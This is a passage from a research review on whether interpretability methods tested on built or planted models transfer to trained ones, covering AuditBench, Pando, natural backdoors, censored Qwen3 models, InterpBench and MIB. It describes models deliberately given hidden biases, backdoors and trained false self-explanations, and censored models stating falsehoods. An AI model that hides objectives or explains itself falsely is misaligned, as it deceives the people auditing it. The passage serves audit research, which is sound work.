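Szablewski and colleagues tested all of these models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average success rate was 41.1% for all the directly trained models, but only 10.8% for those with quirks from the original training stage and 16.3% for the models that learned from another model's answers. The researchers suggest that models fine-tuned after their original training are easier to interpret partly because the fine-tuning data are written in an unnatural style. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers doesn't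 pick up that style.

These differences probably aren't due to chance in training, because retraining with the data in a different order changed the scores very little. But Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the training for only one quirk, and all their models had about a billion parameters.

Szablewski and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues about the effect of adding unrelated data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of it made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk about the same, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents the same and let the strength of the behaviour vary. Some of the weaker traces Minder and colleagues found may therefore reflect weaker behaviour,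 but that can't be the whole explanation, because two of their three models lost much of the trace and little of the behaviour.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. They planted biases in medical models, such as recommending more aggressive treatment for younger patients. These models already had almost no readable trace, and adding chat data made their reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model.

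They recommend mixing the weights instead:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

The parameter q sets how much of the change from fine-tuning the model keeps, from none at q = 0 (the original model) to all of it at q = 1. In one example, the model showed its bias about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak for the study's purposes. Lowering q brought the model's accuracy on medical questions and its reasoning style closer to the original's.

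### Planting can also make a test harder

Planting a behaviour can make interpretability methods look worse than they are if it damages the model, whereas a readable trace makes them look better. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, which restored much of their general ability. They tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into scores for words, and found that it tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most ability.

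The direction of the effect isn't consistent, however. Among Wang, Bau and Wallace's own medical models with a racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed the bias more clearly, but among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more general chat ability revealed it less clearly. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the damage caused the differences.

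The finding affects how to read the Pando results. Zhong and colleagues trained some of the planted models to explain their answers truthfully, some to explain them falsely, and some to give no explanation. They then asked a language model to work out each planted model's hidden rule from ten examples and predict its other answers. Next, they added the output of one tool at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

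| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the answer, helped in all three cases. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens hardly helped. A closer analysis found that the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored and hardly at all on whether the rule used that fact, which may explain why the logit lens helped so little.

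Zhong and colleagues argue that these failures are informative because real audits will be harder than this simple test. Wang, Bau and Wallace's results weaken that argument in the case of the logit lens, since some of its failures may be due to damage from fine-tuning. Fuzzing gives another reason for doubt, since some fuzzers found almost none of LAVA-M's planted bugs but did well on real ones.

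### Why researchers still plant behaviours

In the Pando table, asking a model to explain itself worked better than any of the tools when the explanation was true, but worse than using the ten examples alone when it was false. Zhong and colleagues could separate these cases because they used planted models and controlled how each one was trained to explain itself. With a naturally trained model, nobody could be sure which case applied, and a tool might get credit for information that a simple question would have revealed.

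Planted models also let researchers repeat a test. AuditBench runs each combination of model and tool 16 times, which helps distinguish a useful tool from a lucky run. Researchers can also change one part of the training while keeping the behaviour fixed, which is how Szablewski and colleagues discovered the problem with planting methods. They recommend that researchers keep using planted models, but plant each behaviour in several ways and report how strongly each model shows it.

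### Behaviours that researchers didn't plant

In an earlier study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) directly compared planted and unplanted backdoors, which are fixed changes to an input that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They searched for backdoors that nobody had planted. In one ordinary image classifier, they found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that changed the answer to the same wrong class for about 94% of test images. In a network that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could turn a positive verdict negative.

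Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models for natural backdoors. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65, so they missed at least 250 of the 315 that the team's own detectors found. The true total is unknown, and the team looked only for natural versions of known attacks, so there may be kinds that neither set of tools can detect. *EX-RAY* (2021) also reports that planted backdoors are easier to mitigate than natural ones.

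*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses language models that Chinese companies trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements but sometimes answer correctly, so at least some of the facts must be stored in them. The companies trained this behaviour deliberately, but they made the models for general use, not for testing interpretability methods.

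Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions and collected over 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. The most reliable ways to get truthful answers from the censored model were to have it continue text outside the chat format, show it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tune it to be honest about unrelated subjects. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was true detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Classifiers trained on the model's activations for unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

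Using a behaviour that researchers didn't plant made the labels less certain. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and another language model checked them. Because the labels only mark what is true, the labels can't show whether Qwen3 is suppressing a fact it never mentions or never learned it.

The results also can't be compared directly with AuditBench's, because the tasks were different. Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects to ask about, whereas AuditBench's investigator had to discover what was wrong. Having the model continue raw text helped with the censored models, but in AuditBench this gave no overall improvement unless another language model wrote the prompts. A fairer comparison would plant similar censorship in an uncensored model, match how often the two models give false answers, and run the same tools on both.

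## When does success on built networks transfer to trained ones?

A score on a built network can support three predictions about naturally trained ones, and each needs its own premise:

- A method that fails on built networks will fail on trained ones. This follows if the built networks are no harder than trained ones in any respect that affects the method.
- A method that succeeds on built networks will succeed on trained ones. This needs the reverse: the built networks must be at least as hard in every respect that affects the method.
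- A method that beats another on built networks will also beat it on trained ones. This needs the differences between the two kinds of network to affect both methods about equally, or too little to change their order.

A built network can meet both of the first two premises only if it is exactly as hard as a trained one in every way that affects the method. An easy network is therefore mainly useful for ruling out methods.

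The third prediction doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose method A finds 90% of the true components in a built network without superposition, and method B finds 80%. If superposition in a trained network lowers A's score by 40 percentage points and B's by 10, A finds 50% of the components there and B finds 70%. Both methods did well on the built network, but someone who chose A for its higher score would be using the worse method on the trained one.

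### InterpBench as a worst case

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis". They argue that if a method can't find accurate circuits there, it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The term is confusing, because the argument depends on the networks being easy to interpret. They are small, and each carries out a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues make only the first of the three predictions, and warn that results on InterpBench may not represent results on larger models.

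The premise requires that a small network with one task be no harder to interpret than a language model in any respect. Such a network is easier in some respects, but SIIT networks may be harder in at least two. Their gradients are very small, which may mislead methods that rely on gradients, and components outside the circuit can contribute constants that mislead methods that set activations to zero. A language model may not have either property to the same degree, so a method that fails on an SIIT network because of one of them could still work on a language model.

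Gupta and colleagues also compared ACDC's results on SIIT models with its results on the compiled Tracr models they came from. ACDC ranked edges at least as well on the Tracr model for all but 5 tasks, which suggests that circuits in SIIT models are harder to find. That could be because SIIT models resemble trained networks more closely or because SIIT adds difficulties of its own, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

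### What the realism checks compare

To find out whether SIIT models are realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" networks on the same tasks, using only the correct outputs, and made two comparisons.

The first comparison used KL divergence to measure the difference between histograms of the weights in one matrix of the `frac_prevs` model. For the second, they ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded the network's accuracy at each threshold. They then calculated the correlation between two networks' accuracies across the thresholds. The table compares each kind of built network with the natural one, and the correlations are averages over five tasks.

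| Measure | Tracr | Plain IIT | SIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in weights | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracies | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

By both measures, SIIT models are much closer to natural networks than Tracr models are. But plain IIT models are at least as close, even though Gupta and colleagues concluded that these models don't implement their intended circuits correctly. They also consider the differences between IIT and SIIT models too small to support any strong claim. The measures are therefore evidence of how natural a network looks, but not of whether its circuit is correct or resembles a natural one.

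A histogram can't reveal a mechanism because it ignores where each weight is. These two matrices have the same histogram:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first returns a pair of numbers unchanged, and the second swaps them.

The ACDC comparison is more informative because it involves the network's behaviour, but a correlation ignores the size of the changes. Suppose that at four thresholds a natural network's accuracy is 100%, 90%, 50% and 20%, and a built network's is 100%, 98%, 90% and 84%. The correlation is 1, although the natural network lost 80 points and the built one lost 16. Any two networks that work when intact and fail when ACDC removes nearly everything are also likely to show some correlation.

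Both checks are also narrow. The natural networks are small transformers trained on the same short tasks, so a model can resemble them without resembling a language model. For the ACDC comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained SIIT models with the same architecture as the Tracr models, but the benchmark's own models have extra heads, which give a method more chances to make mistakes.

### How much agreement is due to chance?

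Testing whether a ranking transfers requires a measure of how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau compares every pair of methods. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and n is the number of methods, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

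With only five methods, a tau of 0.6 is weak evidence that two rankings agree, because a random ranking would reach it about 12% of the time. Five methods make ten pairs, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 when two pairs are reversed. Of the 120 possible orderings, one matches a given ranking exactly, 4 reverse one pair and 9 reverse two, so 14 agree at least this well. With ten methods, a random ranking would reach 0.6 only about 1% of the time.

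Tau also gives every reversal the same weight, so a swap between two nearly equal methods counts as much as a swap between an excellent method and a useless one. Someone choosing a method might care more about how far the method that won on the built network falls short of the best available method on the trained one.

### Rankings on one built model and two trained ones

*MIB* provides data for a small comparison. It tests methods on four trained language models and on a model trained to follow a known circuit for the indirect-object task. For the built model, it reports edge-level AUC. The trained models have no labels, so it measures how far circuits of different sizes are from reproducing the full model's behaviour. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

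$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit gap between the right answer and a competing one, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The circuit-model distance is then

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where C_k is the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the edges. A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. In practice, *MIB* uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

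The table shows the scores on the indirect-object task. The three versions of EAP replace activations with their values on another input, with averages, or with constants learned to disrupt the model as little as possible. The two versions of EAP-IG average gradients over points between two inputs or between two sets of activations. Node attribution scores neurons instead of edges. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges, and information flow routes keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. Edge activation patching measures every edge's effect instead of estimating it.

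| Method | Built model, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
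| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Edge activation patching appears to be a counterexample to the worst-case argument, though the evidence is uncertain. It did worse than random scores on the built model but best of all on GPT-2 small. Because the method is slow, the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which they suggest may have hurt its results. Its AUC of 0.28 is also odd, because reversing its ranking would give 0.72. The method apparently picked up real information about the circuit but ranked the edges in the wrong order, possibly because of how the test handled edges with negative effects. It also did badly on Qwen-2.5, so its failure carried over to one of the two trained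 models.

*MIB* doesn't report how well the rankings agree, but Kendall's tau can be calculated from the scores in the table. Pairs with equal scores count as neither agreement nor disagreement, and random scores are left out.

| Methods included | Built model and GPT-2 | Built model and Qwen | GPT-2 and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Without edge activation patching | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
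| Also without the averages and learned-constants versions of EAP | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

For unrelated rankings of ten methods, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25, or more with fewer methods. None of the tau values for the built model is clearly beyond chance. The rankings from the two trained models agree better with each other once edge activation patching is left out. Even that agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests, because several of the methods are variants of one another.

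Part of the disagreement probably comes from scoring the two networks differently. The built model's score depends on labels, while the distance used for GPT-2 measures behaviour when activations outside the circuit come from another input. *MIB* notes that this distance favours methods that also use another input to find the circuit. The averages and learned-constants versions of EAP don't, and they rank near the top on the built model but much lower on GPT-2. Leaving them out improves the agreement, as the last row shows, but this is a weak test because the methods to drop were chosen after seeing the scores. A better test would be to calculate the distance on the built model too and see how much of the disagreement remains.

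EAP-IG with activations, which came first on the built model, transferred better than the overall ranking did. It was best or within 0.01 of the best on all four trained models for the indirect-object task. It was less reliable on harder tasks. For a set of easy school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its distance was 0.30, compared with 0.11 for two other methods. The built model performs only the indirect-object task, so it gives no direct evidence about how methods perform on science questions.

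In a later shared task that used the same benchmark, three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports good results for these methods on the trained models, with distances as low as 0.02 on GPT-2, but lists no scores for the built model, so the results don't extend the comparison between built and trained models.

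### A design for testing transfer

A built network differs from a language model in many ways at once, so a single comparison can't show which difference matters. A better study would start with one network and change one property at a time. The table lists possible ways to do this with existing techniques, and what could go wrong.

| Property | How to change it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions | The network may store its variables differently |
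| Number of circuits | Train one, two or four known circuits into the same network | Circuits may interfere with each other |
| Gradient size | Save copies of the network at several points in training | Early copies may not follow the circuit yet |
| Model size | Add heads and layers outside the circuit | The extra components may learn part of the task |

After every change, researchers would have to test the labels again, because the network may no longer match them.

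Testing every combination of four properties at three levels each would take 3⁴ = 81 settings. Changing one property at a time takes nine, a baseline and two changes to each property. A tenth setting, with every property at its most realistic level, could reveal problems that arise only in combination. Training five networks per setting would show how much scores vary by chance between training runs, and would bring the total to 50 networks for each program. Most InterpBench models took one to eight hours each to train, so at that rate the 50 networks would take 50 to 400 hours on a single GPU.

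If a method's score falls steadily as superposition increases, its success on networks without superposition is a poor guide to how well it will work on language models. If two methods rank in the same order in all ten settings, we have better reason to expect that order elsewhere. A property that nobody thought to vary could still matter.

Researchers should also hold out whole ways of building networks. For example, they could develop a method on compiled and SIIT models, then test it on pretrained models with a known algorithm inserted. Networks built the same way may share an artifact, such as the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations, and a method can exploit it on all of them. Holding out individual networks wouldn't reveal this. Some designers of binary-similarity tests keep all the code from one project in the same split for a similar reason, although applying the idea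 to ways of building networks is an inference.

The last step is to run the methods on trained models. Nobody has labels for these, so researchers can check only whether a method's explanation predicts the results of new experiments. If none of the methods succeed, there is no ranking to compare with the one from built networks. Bundt and colleagues had this problem when none of their fuzzers found a real bug.

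The new experiments must differ from those used to choose the explanation. *MIB* shows why with the hypothesis that Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. In 27 + 64 = 91, for example, 7 + 4 produces a carry. If researchers replace the activation that supposedly holds this carry with its value from 21 + 60 = 81, which has no carry, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will change from 91 to 81. On pairs like this, the hypothesis seemed to hold for last-token activations in the middle layers.

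But those activations might hold the tens digit of the answer instead. Copying the 8 from 81 also turns 91 into 81, so this experiment can't distinguish the two hypotheses. A random second problem, such as 42 + 29 = 71, can separate them. This problem has a carry, so copying the carry should leave the answer at 91, while copying the tens digit should change it to 71. With random pairs, the carry hypothesis failed completely.

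*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler case. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If researchers keep only one node and set the other to 0, the output is still right for every input. Three explanations are therefore perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and both. But if researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the real output becomes 1, while the explanation with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both nodes.

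In general, if at least one explanation fits every experiment perfectly, adding new kinds of experiment can rule out other explanations but can't make a rejected one acceptable again. It's obvious which experiments to add in this small network, but finding the right ones is an open problem in a language model, where a second pathway may be active only in certain contexts.

### Floors and ceilings

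The same score can mean different things for a built network and a trained one. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) examines this for probes, which are simple models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence that the network represents the variable.

Garg compares every probe with two reference points. The floor is how well some simple part of the input predicts the variable without the network. The ceiling is how well the complete input can predict it. The normalized score is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

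$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

R² is the share of the variable's variance that a prediction explains.

To test this, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on its reported sampling error and on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the network has to infer. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight. Because Garg generated the data, the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly, with the floor using only the sampling errors.

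| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Larger share of sampling error | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target. The probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before, so the drop does not indicate a failure to transfer. Comparing only raw scores would have wrongly attributed the drop to the network's representation.

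Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models. Some results held up. Probes trained to tell true statements about numbers from false ones reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49. Other results looked much weaker. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that read only the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98.

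For a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe for the colour of each square scored 0.74. This was below the floor of 0.80, which came from a record of which player placed each disc and ignored the rule that flips discs. The low score doesn't show that the network lacks the information, because the floor could use nonlinear predictors, and a nonlinear probe on the activations recovered 45% of the gap between floor and ceiling. A linear probe also reached 0.99 when the target was whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent. The result depends on the choice of floor and probe. Garg recommends stating the target, the simple inputs behind the floor and the full input behind the ceiling before looking at the scores, and reporting several floors if no single one is obvious.

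The same calculation helps with tests on known circuits, though applying it there is an inference. In the benchmark by Khan and colleagues, an agent could tag 64% of components correctly without examining any network. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 79% is 42% of the way from that floor to a perfect score, while Qwen3-Coder's 67% is 8% of the way. The difference between the two is much larger on this scale than in the raw scores.

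### Networks with nothing to find

A floor measures how well a simple predictor performs without the network. A negative control keeps the network and the method but removes the mechanism the method should find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone made some appear to respond.

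The paper recommends a similar check for networks. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can give a statistically significant result.

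The paper applies this test to probes of BERT, an early Google language model, using 100 random copies of the model. The probes had to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. As with sparse autoencoders on untrained networks, this is probably because random layers preserve information from the text.

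Some results pass the test. For probes that predict a place's location from its name, the paper kept Pythia-160M's trained token encodings and randomized the layers above them. The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the encodings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's later layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond what the encodings contained.

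The paper acknowledges that this test is a low bar. A method may do better on a trained network than on a random one and still give the wrong explanation. Built networks allow a stricter control, though the paper does not propose it. SIIT can train two networks on the same program but assign the program's steps to different heads, so that the networks behave almost identically but have different labels. A method that named the same heads in both would be wrong about at least one of them, and testing it on only one network might not reveal the error.

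### Judging methods by their usefulness

Some researchers would avoid the problem of transfer by judging methods on real tasks. If an explanation helps someone predict a trained model's behaviour, or find or correct a fault in it, the explanation is useful, whether or not it is the only correct one. For example, an engineer who removes a bias from a model can measure the bias before and after. That measurement requires no built network or labelled circuit, and it is made on the model people will use.

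*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares much of this view, and holds that no single explanation is right for every purpose. But it warns that a test of usefulness can produce false discoveries if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty. An auditor who finds a fault with a tool's help might have found it anyway. AuditBench addressed this by running the same automated investigator with and without each tool. A further control would be to give the investigator the tool's output for a different model, to check whether any benefit comes from the information or from the extra prompting.

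Some useful tasks also need known answers. To score an audit for hidden objectives, someone has to know what the objective is, which usually means planting it. Success may then not transfer, because the planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Predicting behaviour on new inputs doesn't have this problem, since researchers can check the predictions by running the model.

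Showing that a method is useful also doesn't show how many faults it misses. If a method helps an auditor find five faults in a language model, those faults are real regardless of how the method scored on built networks. But the auditor can't tell whether the model had five faults or five hundred. In a built network, the auditor can know the total, but only for the kinds of fault that the builder thought to include.
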